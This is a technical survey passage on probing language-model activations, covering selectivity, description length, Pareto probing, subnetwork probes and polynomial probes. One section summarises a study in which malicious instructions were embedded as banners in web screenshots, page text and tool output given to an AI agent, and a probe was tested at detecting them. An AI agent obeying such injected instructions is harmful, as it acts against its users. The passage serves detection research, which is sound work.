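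The non-linear probes had a real advantage on dependency edges. The simplest probe for this task is *bilinear*. It multiplies numbers from one word's activation by numbers from the other's, and scores the pair by a weighted sum of the products. With default settings its accuracy was 89.0%, against 92.3% for an MLP probe with one hidden layer and 93.9% with two. Selectivity was low for all three, at 6.6, −0.7 and 1.9. After Hewitt and Liang tuned each probe for selectivity, the accuracies were 91.0%, 90.5% and 92.8%, so only the probe with two hidden layers still outperformed the bilinear one. They conclude that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

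High selectivity would not show whether the network or the probe performs the computation, because a control task only measures how well a probe can memorise a label for each word. The width-two probe in the calculator example does the addition itself, but it would do badly on a control task because it has far too little capacity to memorise random tags for thousands of words.

### Control accuracy depends on the network as well

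Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, since no network has seen the random tags. But the probe has to recognise the word first, and some activations make that easier than others. The same linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Its accuracy on real tags was also slightly higher on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. Researchers had taken such gaps in real-tag accuracy as evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's alternative explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and probes use it as a shortcut.

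Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. They trained the same probes on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on a copy with random weights. If the assumption were true, control accuracy would be the same on both.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control task, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Control task, random GPT-2 (%) |
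|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy on the random copy fell by 24 points for the MLP probe and 13 points for the linear probe. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network, so a figure measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The two probes are also not directly comparable, because the linear probe used only the last layer and the MLP probe used a learned mixture of all twelve.

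The third method, prompting, has no separate classifier. It adds the word to be tagged to the end of the text and trains up to 200 artificial input vectors, placed at the beginning, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the right tag. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80 compared with 24.43 for the MLP probe and 40.81 for the linear one. It is the best of the three on the random-network test, because its accuracy there is only 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always giving the most common tag. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trust the random-network test more. However, they point out that the artificial vectors have to work through GPT-2's own layers, and random layers may prevent the vectors from being trained effectively. Low accuracy on a random network might then be weak evidence of how much the method learns on a trained one.

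### Untrained networks and repeated words

The random copy of GPT-2 is an untrained-network baseline, used because whatever a probe can read from a network with random weights can't be the result of training. These baselines often score surprisingly well. When Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word before any context), a linear probe reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging. An MLP probe with 1,000 units reached 97.1%, slightly above its 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer.

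The result of an untrained baseline depends heavily on which weights the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, which preserved much of what the model had learned about individual words. Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all the weights, and their linear probe fell to 39%. Two papers that report an "untrained baseline" may therefore have removed very different parts of what the model learned.

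Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the data are often the cause when trained and untrained networks score alike. They examined 17 datasets commonly used for probing and found that many test examples also appear in the training data. By their measure, a rule that repeats the label remembered from training gets 97% of the Penn Treebank part-of-speech test right, but only 3% of a dataset about relations between nouns.

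They then removed the test examples that this rule could answer and used the rest to test probes on the language models BERT and RoBERTa and on random versions of both. On 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for the random networks than for the trained ones. For example, in a task that divides sentences into short phrases, an MLP probe lost 10% of its accuracy on trained BERT and 32% on random BERT. Four of the other six datasets had few repeated examples to remove, so little could change. The remaining two, both about predicting dependency edges, had many repeated examples, but accuracy did not fall further for the random networks.

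Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary linear and MLP probes can tell trained networks from random ones when the test is fair. Part of the problem therefore lies in the dataset rather than the probe. Researchers can make memorising harder by limiting the probe's size, but removing repeated examples makes memorising less useful while still allowing the probe to find properties that the network stores non-linearly.

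### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures description length instead of fixing a probe's size in advance. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels when the sender and receiver both already have the activations. If the labels follow a simple rule that a probe can find in the activations, the sender can save most of the bits by sending the rule, but the bits used to send the rule count towards the total.

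The *online code* conveys the rule without ever sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a seed, and divide the labels into S blocks. Alice sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way. The total is

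L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p_{S−1}(block S)],

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block.

Take 800 balanced yes/no labels for each of two properties, A and B. With invented figures for the cross-entropy, the calculation is as follows.

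| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label, A | Total bits, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| All | | | 230 | | 350 |

After 400 examples the probes are equally good, so final accuracy alone might not show a difference. Property B takes 120 more bits because the probe needed more examples to learn it. If a probe trained on all 800 labels also has a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits per label, encoding the labels with that probe takes 80 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest, 150 bits for A and 270 for B, as the bits needed to describe the probe.

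Their other method, the *variational code*, pays for the weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) + expected cross-entropy of the labels in bits,

where α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand and β is the distribution after training. A weight that could take many values without harming the predictions needs little precision and costs few bits. With a suitable α, training also removes units that cost more bits than they save.

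Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the online code length in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
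| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layers 1 and 2, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by six to eight points, while the random tags take five to six times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is still 1.7 times as long. Voita and Titov say that accuracy gives the wrong answer here, but it might be fairer to say that accuracy and code length measure different things. A word embedding identifies the word but not its context, and a real tag often depends on context, whereas a random tag never does. The probe can therefore reach a higher maximum accuracy on random tags, even though it needs more examples to get there.

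The variational code also reduced the probes' size. On layer 1, training left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task. Researchers can therefore find a workable size without trying many widths by hand, but it isn't the smallest that works. Hewitt and Liang's single layer of ten units had reached 97.2% on the development set, close to the pruned probe's 97.7% on the test set.

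Description length was less sensitive to the choice of probe than accuracy was. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of probe depth and width on layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the control task had the longer code in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's layers by code length also stayed the same over five seeds, while the ranking by accuracy did not.

Description length usually separated trained networks from untrained ones too. On a second part-of-speech dataset, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, with an online code of 192,000 bits, and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings, with an online code of 294,000 bits. Voita and Titov report that the online and variational codes agree, and they mostly do. However, in a task about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly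 longer for trained ELMo (56,800 bits) than for the random version (54,300), while the online code was shorter for trained ELMo.

A more general objection is that the variational code depends on α. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, note that a researcher can always choose α to make a favoured probe look simple, even one that nobody would otherwise call simple. The online code avoids this choice because it uses only the probe's predictions. But it still depends on the training procedure, so a probe that trains badly on small samples will get a long code even if a good solution exists.

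### The frontier between accuracy and complexity

Selectivity and description length each reduce the comparison to one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue for treating accuracy and complexity separately. They call a probe *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and these probes form a frontier.

Hewitt and Liang's dependency-edge results can serve as an example, with control accuracy as the measure of complexity.

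| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | Yes |
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | No |
| Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | Yes |
| One hidden layer, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | No |
| Two hidden layers, 50 units each | 92.8 | 89.8 | Yes |
| Two hidden layers, default | 93.9 | 92.0 | Yes |
| One hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | No |
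| One hidden layer, dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | No |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | Yes |

No probe with one hidden layer is on the frontier, since for each one there is another probe that is more accurate and memorises less. Some of the gaps are only a tenth of a point, so a different seed could reverse them. The bilinear probe with dropout has the highest selectivity (16.7), but it is more than four points less accurate than the best MLP probe. With the frontier, researchers can decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy against memorisation.

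Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight table and by its *nuclear norm*, a measure of the table's overall size that tends to be smaller when the rank is low. For MLP probes, they shuffled the training labels and recorded how many of the shuffled labels each probe could fit. The shuffled-label measure works for any type of probe and does not require agreement on a distribution over weights. The team trained 50 MLP probes for each combination of language, task and type of activation, with up to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units.

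Choosing the simplest probe can be as misleading as choosing the most accurate one. In experiments on part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes on fixed word vectors were more accurate than probes on BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. Even vectors that encode only the identity of the word beat BERT. A very simple probe can do little more than use the word's identity, so it is more accurate on activations that encode that identity plainly.

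The tasks were also too easy to show much of a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Simple MLP probes did as well as complex ones, and looking words up in a dictionary made from the training data gave 86% accuracy on English parts of speech. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore turned to full dependency parsing, where a probe has to find the parent of every word in a sentence. They summarised each frontier by its *hypervolume*, the area under it, which is larger when probes reach high accuracy at low complexity. For English, it was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText's fixed word vectors. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

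They also distinguish between restricting what a probe can compute and making some solutions less likely. A limit on rank rules some functions out. A penalty on the nuclear norm only discourages them, so the probe can still learn any function that fits the data well enough to outweigh the penalty. Two probes described as "simple" may be simple in only one of these senses, which matters when comparing a narrow MLP probe with a wide one trained with strong weight decay.

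### Probing by removing weights

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tried to avoid adding a non-linear probe by searching for a part of BERT that already performs the task. They set some of BERT's weights to zero, left the others unchanged, and used a linear classifier to turn the output into labels.

Choosing which weights to keep is a yes/no decision for each weight, which ordinary training can't adjust gradually. Cao, Sanh and Rush therefore multiply each weight by a random number between 0 and 1 and train the distribution that this number comes from. The training objective is

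average loss on the task + λ × expected share of weights kept,

so a larger λ removes more weights. The method can also make one decision for a whole neuron or for a whole table of weights.

They compared it with an MLP probe on trained BERT, on BERT with its layers reset to random weights, and on BERT with its word embeddings reset as well. The scores are percentages, and each task has its own standard measure.

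| Task | Probe | Trained | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Recognising names | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

The subnetwork probe scored higher than the MLP probe on trained BERT in all three tasks, by ten points in dependency parsing. Cao and colleagues also say that it does worse on random networks and so learns less by itself. It did do worse in named entity recognition, and in parsing when everything was reset. But in part-of-speech tagging it scored higher than the MLP probe on both random networks, and in parsing with only the layers reset the two were level.

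Complexity here is the number of bits needed to transmit each probe. The subnetwork probe needs 72 bits when it makes one yes/no decision for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, and at that size it was still accurate on part-of-speech tagging and parsing. The MLP probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. The 72 bits cover only the yes/no decisions, not the classifier on top, which both methods train and which has real-valued weights.

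The low bit count also comes with a drawback for interpretation. An ordinary probe reads the network's normal activations, while this method changes the network and so produces new ones. It shows that BERT contains a subnetwork that can do the task, but not necessarily that the property is present in an activation when BERT runs normally. Later researchers have used the method mainly to find subnetworks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapts it and drops the trained classifier. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the original form.

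### Shuffled labels

A control task still has a pattern to learn, because every occurrence of a word has the same tag. If a researcher shuffles the labels over individual examples, "run" may be labelled a noun in one sentence and an adverb in the next, and the probe can fit the training set only by memorising each example. Nothing it learns this way helps it label new examples. Researchers therefore use accuracy on new sentences in control tasks to measure how well a probe can look words up, and the training score on shuffled labels to measure whether it can fit labels that follow no rule. Shuffling also works when the inputs have no recurring units such as words.

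Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used shuffled labels in a study of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in the material it reads. They drew banners with malicious instructions onto screenshots of web pages and gave the screenshots to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. They trained a linear probe to distinguish steps with a banner from clean ones. Its input combined activations from six layers, summarised in five ways, giving 107,520 numbers per step. The training set contained several hundred steps from 48 recorded browsing sessions.

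Trained on the true labels, the probe had an AUC of 0.998 on 20 new sessions. After Li, Fan and Zhuang shuffled the training labels, the probe reached an AUC of 1.000 on the training set and 0.492 on the true labels of the test set. Cover's counting result predicts this perfect training score when a linear probe has far more parameters than examples.

The test AUC of 0.492 with shuffled labels gives limited information about the original experiment, because the AUC should average 0.5 over many shuffles whether that experiment was good or bad. A value far from 0.5 might indicate a mistake, such as true labels left in the training set. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how far chance alone can move the AUC with 20 test sessions.

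The high AUC on true labels shows that the probe found something that carries over to new sessions. To find out what it was, Li, Fan and Zhuang replaced the malicious text with meaningless characters and kept the banner's position, colour, font and length. The same probe separated these banners from clean steps with an AUC of 0.998, the same as with the malicious text. Its AUC for ranking malicious banners above meaningless ones was only 0.489, with a 95% interval from 0.327 to 0.647. The AUC was 0.718 against banners with harmless instructions, such as a tip about the page, and 0.990 against banners without text. The probe had mostly learned to detect banners with text in them, though it may also have been somewhat sensitive to what the text said.

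They found a different shortcut when they put the malicious instructions into the page's underlying text or into the output of a tool. The probe's AUC was 0.705 for the page text and 0.771 for the tool output. A classifier that used only four numbers, including the increase in the prompt's length over the clean version, reached an AUC of 1.000 in both cases. Shuffling the labels could not have exposed either shortcut, because it breaks the connection between the labels and every feature of the input at once, including the banner's appearance, the prompt's length and the meaning of the instructions.

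## Forms a small non-linear probe can take, and how to read them

Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe's parameter count can be a poor guide to how much it can memorise. The probe with the fewest parameters also may not be the one with the fewest hidden units, the one that uses the fewest directions of activation space, or the one whose formula has the lowest degree.

### Four measures of size

Linear and quadratic probes have no hidden units to count, unlike MLP probes, but probes can also be described by their number of directions and their degree. The number of directions is how many different weighted sums of the activation the score depends on. A linear probe has one direction, because its score depends only on w·x. The degree is the largest number of activation entries multiplied together in any term of the formula, which is one for a linear probe and two for a quadratic probe. A ReLU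 probe has no degree, because its score has sharp corners and so isn't a polynomial.

The table compares these measures for d-dimensional activations. The third and fourth rows show smaller versions of the quadratic probe, which add a single square or product to a linear score.

| Probe | Parameters | d = 64 | d = 5,120 | Most directions used | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d + 1 | 65 | 5,121 | 1 | 1 |
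| MLP, h units | h(d + 2) + 1 | 133 (h = 2) | 10,245 (h = 2) | h | none |
| Linear plus one square, λ(u·x)² | 2(d + 1) | 130 | 10,242 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear plus one product, α(u·x + c)(v·x + e) | 3d + 4 | 196 | 15,364 | 3 | 2 |
| Projection to k dimensions, then quadratic | kd + k(k + 1)/2 + k + 1 | 134 (k = 2) | 10,246 (k = 2) | k | 2 |
| Full quadratic | d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 | 2,145 | 13,114,881 | d | 2 |

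The full quadratic probe has d/2 + 1 times as many parameters as the linear one, which is 33 times as many for the small network and 2,561 times as many for the large one. The other probes' parameter counts grow only in proportion to d. An MLP probe would need about 2,560 hidden units to have as many parameters as the full quadratic probe at d = 5,120.

*WAQS* (2026), a method for reading and steering concepts in language models, avoids this growth by replacing the full table of weights with a sum of R products. At d = 4,096, the full table has about 16.7 million entries, or 8.4 million if x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ share a weight. With R between 4 and 16, the products need between 32,768 and 131,072 weights. The method relies on the hypothesis that a concept occupies only a few directions. But at d = 64, a low-rank probe with 16 products has 2,161 parameters, slightly more than the full quadratic.

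The measures can also rank probes differently. For the three clusters on a line, the MLP solution −|u| needs two hidden units but only one direction. The quadratic solution −u² also uses one direction, but has degree two and no hidden units.

A probe can have fewer parameters than an ordinary linear probe. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) gives an example from Othello-GPT, whose activations have 512 entries. Linear probes for the three possible states of each of the 64 squares need 192 directions, or 98,304 weights. The tensor-product probe builds all 192 directions from shared parts, one set for squares and one for states, and reaches the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters. Each of its scores is still a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the probe is linear and saves parameters by constraining its directions.

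### Reading ReLU units

A hidden unit computes ReLU(w·x + b). The points where w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary that divides activation space in two. The unit acts as a half-space detector: it outputs zero on one side of the boundary, and on the other its output grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The weights w set the direction in which the output grows, the bias b sets the position of the boundary, and the output weight a determines how fast the score rises or falls beyond it.

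Two units have two boundaries, which divide the space into at most four regions. Within each region the score is linear, so a person can write out the whole function of a width-two probe:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | c |
| on | off | a₁(w₁·x + b₁) + c |
| off | on | a₂(w₂·x + b₂) + c |
| on | on | a₁(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂(w₂·x + b₂) + c |

The number of regions can double with each extra unit, so ten units can produce 1,024 different linear formulas. Nobody can take in that many at once, even though each unit is as simple as before. Real data may fall into only a few of these regions, so it helps to count the on/off patterns that occur in the data.

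This describes the probe's geometry but not what its directions mean. To find that out, a researcher can look at the examples that activate a unit or compare w with the directions of linear probes trained on known properties.

### Reading a quadratic form

The weights of a quadratic probe are hard to read entry by entry, but diagonalising the table A turns them into a sum of squares. If A gives xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ equal weights, there are d perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d of length 1 (the eigenvectors) and d numbers λ₁, …, λ_d (the eigenvalues) such that

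xᵀAx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)².

The score curves upwards along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, rising in both directions away from some centre, and curves downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue. The linear term w·x moves the centre without changing the curvature. Along an eigenvector with a zero eigenvalue, the score changes at a constant rate or not at all.

If only two directions matter, the signs of their eigenvalues give the shape of the boundary between "yes" and "no":

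| Eigenvalues | Usual boundary | What the probe detects |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Ellipse | Distance from a centre |
| Opposite signs | Hyperbola | Two features whose effects multiply |
| One is zero | Parabola, or two parallel lines | Distance from a centre along one direction |

The product x₁x₂, for example, equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² and has eigenvalues of +½ and −½. Any single product of two weighted sums has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A probe with one product therefore can't have an elliptical boundary around a cluster, but a full quadratic probe can.

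The sizes of the eigenvalues are harder to interpret than their signs because they depend on how the activations are scaled. If an activation entry's values are doubled, the weight on its square must fall to a quarter to keep the probe's scores the same. An invertible linear change of coordinates can alter all the sizes, but it preserves the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. This matters in language models, whose activations can vary far more in some directions than in others. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found an output entry in an early part of GPT-2 with about 100 times the median variance. The variation of a direction's term λ(v·x)² across the data is a better guide to its importance than the size of λ.

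Sometimes the data don't determine even the signs. In the calculator network, p and q are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Two quadratic probes for an odd sum are

−(p + q − 1)², with eigenvalues −2 and 0, and

p + q − 2pq, with eigenvalues −1 and +1.

The first probe looks like a distance from a centre and the second like a product of features, but their scores differ by exactly 1 on all four combinations of p and q, so they rank every example the same way. They disagree only where there are no data. At p = q = ½, for example, the first gives the same score as for an odd sum, while the second gives a score halfway between its scores for odd and even sums. Eigenvalues describe the fitted formula everywhere, including places where the network never produces an activation.

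### Plotting a projection

Another option is to reduce each activation to two weighted sums and train a small classifier on those two numbers. A researcher can then plot every example as a point, colour it by its label and draw the classifier's boundary. The plot shows the whole function, however complicated the classifier is. A width-two MLP probe has this form, since its score depends only on w₁·x and w₂·x.

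One way to choose the projection is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. PCA doesn't use the labels, so with two dimensions and a quadratic classifier, only six numbers are fitted to the labels. But the property may depend on directions with little variance, which PCA can discard. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) used PCA to reduce activations from three Pythia models to 64 dimensions, then trained a full quadratic probe to distinguish singular from plural words. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives.

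| Entries per activation | Linear, all entries | Quadratic, after PCA | Full quadratic, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| 768 | 0.926 | 0.912 | too costly |
| 1,024 | 0.929 | 0.855 | too costly |

The PCA probe did worse than the linear probe every time, although it had at least twice as many parameters. The full quadratic probe had 131,841 parameters at d = 512 and did no better than the linear probe, although it took 44 minutes to train instead of 38 seconds. A linear probe seems to be enough to read grammatical number, so the extra terms did not help.

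Training the projection on the labels avoids the information loss from PCA but brings back the capacity problem. With 5,120 numbers per activation and 2,400 training examples, the projection could separate the training examples into two neat groups even if their labels were random, so the plot should show examples not used in training.

### Different weights, same function

Two MLP probes can have completely different weights and still compute the same function. The order of the hidden units makes no difference, because the probe adds up their outputs. Their scale is also arbitrary. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its output weight by c changes nothing. All three of these probes compute −|u|:

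| Probe | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −ReLU(u) | −ReLU(−u) |
| Reordered | −ReLU(−u) | −ReLU(u) |
| Rescaled | −0.5·ReLU(2u) | −4·ReLU(−0.25u) |

Ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and each ordering can be rescaled in infinitely many ways. Scaling every w to length 1 and sorting the units by output weight removes most of this ambiguity. It does not help with units that are off for every example, because their weights could be almost anything.

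Training constrains the weights even less when the activation has more entries than there are training examples. With 2,400 examples and 5,120 entries, a unit's weights can change in at least 2,720 perpendicular directions without affecting any training score. Plain gradient descent changes these weights only by adding multiples of the training activations, so in those directions they keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Two probes can therefore have weights that look almost unrelated, yet give identical scores on the whole training set.

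Quadratic probes have less of this problem. If A is symmetric, a given quadratic function has only one set of weights. But a product such as (u·x)(v·x) stays the same when u doubles and v halves, so one should multiply products out before comparing them.

It is safer to compare the functions directly, by running both probes on the same new examples and checking whether they rank them similarly. Rankings are the useful comparison because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Two probes can rank the examples identically even if one's scores are twice the other's, or their cubes.

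### Why Lee and Kondor favour polynomials

A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary too. Lee and Kondor use this to work out which families of probes a researcher should consider. They start with a thought experiment about two language models whose scores for every possible next word match on every input.

At its last layer, a language model computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant. Suppose that both models have d numbers per activation and that neither the activations nor the words' weight vectors are confined to fewer than d dimensions. Take d words with independent weight vectors and, for now, ignore the constants. If x and y are the two models' activations for the same input, and the tables L and M hold the weights for these words, then equal scores mean that

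Lx = My, and so y = M⁻¹Lx.

The two activations differ only by an invertible linear map G and, if we include the constants, possibly a shift t. So y = Gx + t, which is an *affine* change of coordinates.

Every probe on the first model then has a counterpart on the second that gives each input the same score. Lee and Kondor require a probe family to contain the counterpart of each of its members. Otherwise a property could seem readable in one model and not in the other, even though both hold the same information. A family that allows only squares of individual entries doesn't meet this requirement. If the change of coordinates replaces x₁ with x₁ + x₂, the square x₁² becomes x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and the family doesn't allow the product x₁x₂.

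Their other requirement is that the probe be shallow. They call a probe shallow if its family is a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning all the weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. For linear probes, the list is x₁, …, x_d and the constant 1.

They prove that only one kind of family of continuous functions meets both requirements, apart from the family that contains only zero. It consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the case of degree one and full quadratic probes the case of degree two. The proof is easiest to follow for a single number x:

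1. The family contains every shifted copy f(x + h) of each function f. It therefore contains (f(x + h) − f(x))/h and, in the limit, the derivative of f. The only finite-dimensional families with this property consist of polynomials, exponentials, waves such as sin x, and combinations of these.
2. The family also contains every stretched copy of each function. If it contained eˣ, it would contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list could produce them all. The same argument rules out waves and leaves only polynomials.
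3. With several entries, mixing the coordinates turns one term of the highest degree into all terms of that degree, as x₁² produced x₁x₂ above. Taking derivatives then gives all the lower degrees.

The theorem does not cover MLP probes. The family of width-two MLP probes is stable, because a ReLU unit is still a ReLU unit after an affine change of coordinates, but it does not meet the definition of shallow. The sum of two width-two probes usually needs four units, and a family that contained all such sums would need unlimited width. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that small MLP probes distort what they measure.

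The same objection applies to the probe with one product, which Lee and Kondor use in most of their experiments. This family is stable, but it isn't a linear space either, because the sum of two products is usually not a single product. Its advantage over an MLP probe is that it is contained in the full quadratics, a family that is both stable and a linear space.

The proof of the symmetry covers only the final layer, where the output is a simple function of the activation. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries. Researchers often probe middle layers, as Lee and Kondor do in most of their Pythia experiments. For these layers, the requirement of affine stability is an assumption.

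### Testing the polynomial probes

In the simplest test, a random affine map placed two values a and b, each −1 or +1, in a 64-dimensional activation. The label was true when a equaled b, which is XOR with the labels reversed. Over five seeds, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while a full quadratic probe had 1.000.

Lee and Kondor then placed 2N points evenly around a circle and gave neighbours opposite labels. For every N from 2 to 8, a polynomial of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and couldn't fit even the training points, while one of degree N classified 98.5% to 99.5% of new points correctly. The probe for N = 8 needs degree eight, even though all the points lie in a plane. A high-degree probe can therefore still be easy to plot if it uses only a few directions.

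An experiment tested the low-rank versions on predicting a rectangle's area from activations that held its width and height along with noise. The score is R², the share of the variation in area that the probe explains.

| Probe | Parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 65 | 0.853 |
| Linear plus 1 product | 196 | 0.984 |
| Linear plus 16 products | 2,161 | 0.992 |
| Full quadratic | 2,145 | 1.000 |

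The area is a single product, so one product should be enough for a near-perfect fit. Lee and Kondor attribute the small shortfall to training. Unlike fitting the full quadratic, fitting products is a non-convex problem, so the probe with 16 products did slightly worse than the full quadratic despite having more parameters.

#### Subject–verb agreement

The main test on language models was to detect whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech. They applied each probe to both words and fed the 60 scores into a small second probe, called a head. The table shows the AUC of three heads on Pythia models of different sizes.

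| Head | Parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61 | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| One product | 184 | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Full quadratic | 1,891 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |

A head with one product beat the linear head by 16.8 to 20.0 AUC points. It was also more accurate and easier to read than the full quadratic, which can compute everything the product head can and has ten times as many parameters. The full quadratic overfitted. Its training AUC was at least 0.995 on every model, and the gap between its training and test results was 5 to 11 times as large as the product head's.

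A linear head can have an AUC well above 0.5 on such a task without detecting agreement. If 63% of the words were singular, for instance, a head that just counted singular words would score about 0.74, because most agreeing pairs would be singular.

This experiment supports the product head as a way to combine known features, but it gives no evidence that Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb from different sentences so the probe couldn't use clues about the sentence. The model therefore never processed the two words together, and the head had to compute agreement itself. A researcher also needs to know which features to combine, because the 30 linear probes need their own labels.

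In a related comparison on the largest Pythia model, a quadratic head with nine inputs, all based on scores for grammatical number, had a balanced accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.730 for a probe with 3,072 inputs from the raw activations. The comparison is not quite fair to raw activations, because that probe multiplied each entry of the subject's activation only by the same entry of the verb's. This makes it depend on the choice of coordinates, a weakness described in Lee and Kondor's theory.

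Other targets gained less. When the label required a word to have three grammatical properties at once, degree two raised the AUC by 0.2 to 2.0 points over degree one, and degree three added at most 0.1 points more. For a safety monitor that flagged either compliance with a risky request or refusal of a harmless one, the AUC rose from 0.906 with a linear head to 0.976 with one product.

#### Does a property have a fixed degree?

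Lee and Kondor also argue that the lowest degree a probe needs depends on the task, not the layer. They gave two Pythia models sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, trained a linear probe for each of A, B and C, and combined the three scores. At all six layers tested in each model, "A and B" needed degree one, "exactly one of A and B" needed degree two, and "an odd number of A, B and C" needed degree three.

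But the polynomials received only the three scores, so they couldn't use any other information in the layer. If a layer had already computed the answer to "exactly one of A and B", a linear probe on the full activation could have read it directly. The required degree depends on the probe's inputs, which differ between layers. In the calculator network, it falls from two to one between the early layer and the next.

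#### Retraining after a change of coordinates

If a probe family is stable, an equivalent probe exists in the new coordinates, but training may not find it. To measure this, Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine changes to a 29-number summary of Pythia-70m's activations and retrained each probe every time. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0011 for the product probe, 0.0040 for the full quadratic and 0.0030 for a quadratic with squares only. The squares-only probe varied less than the full quadratic, even though the full quadratic family is stable and the squares-only family is not.

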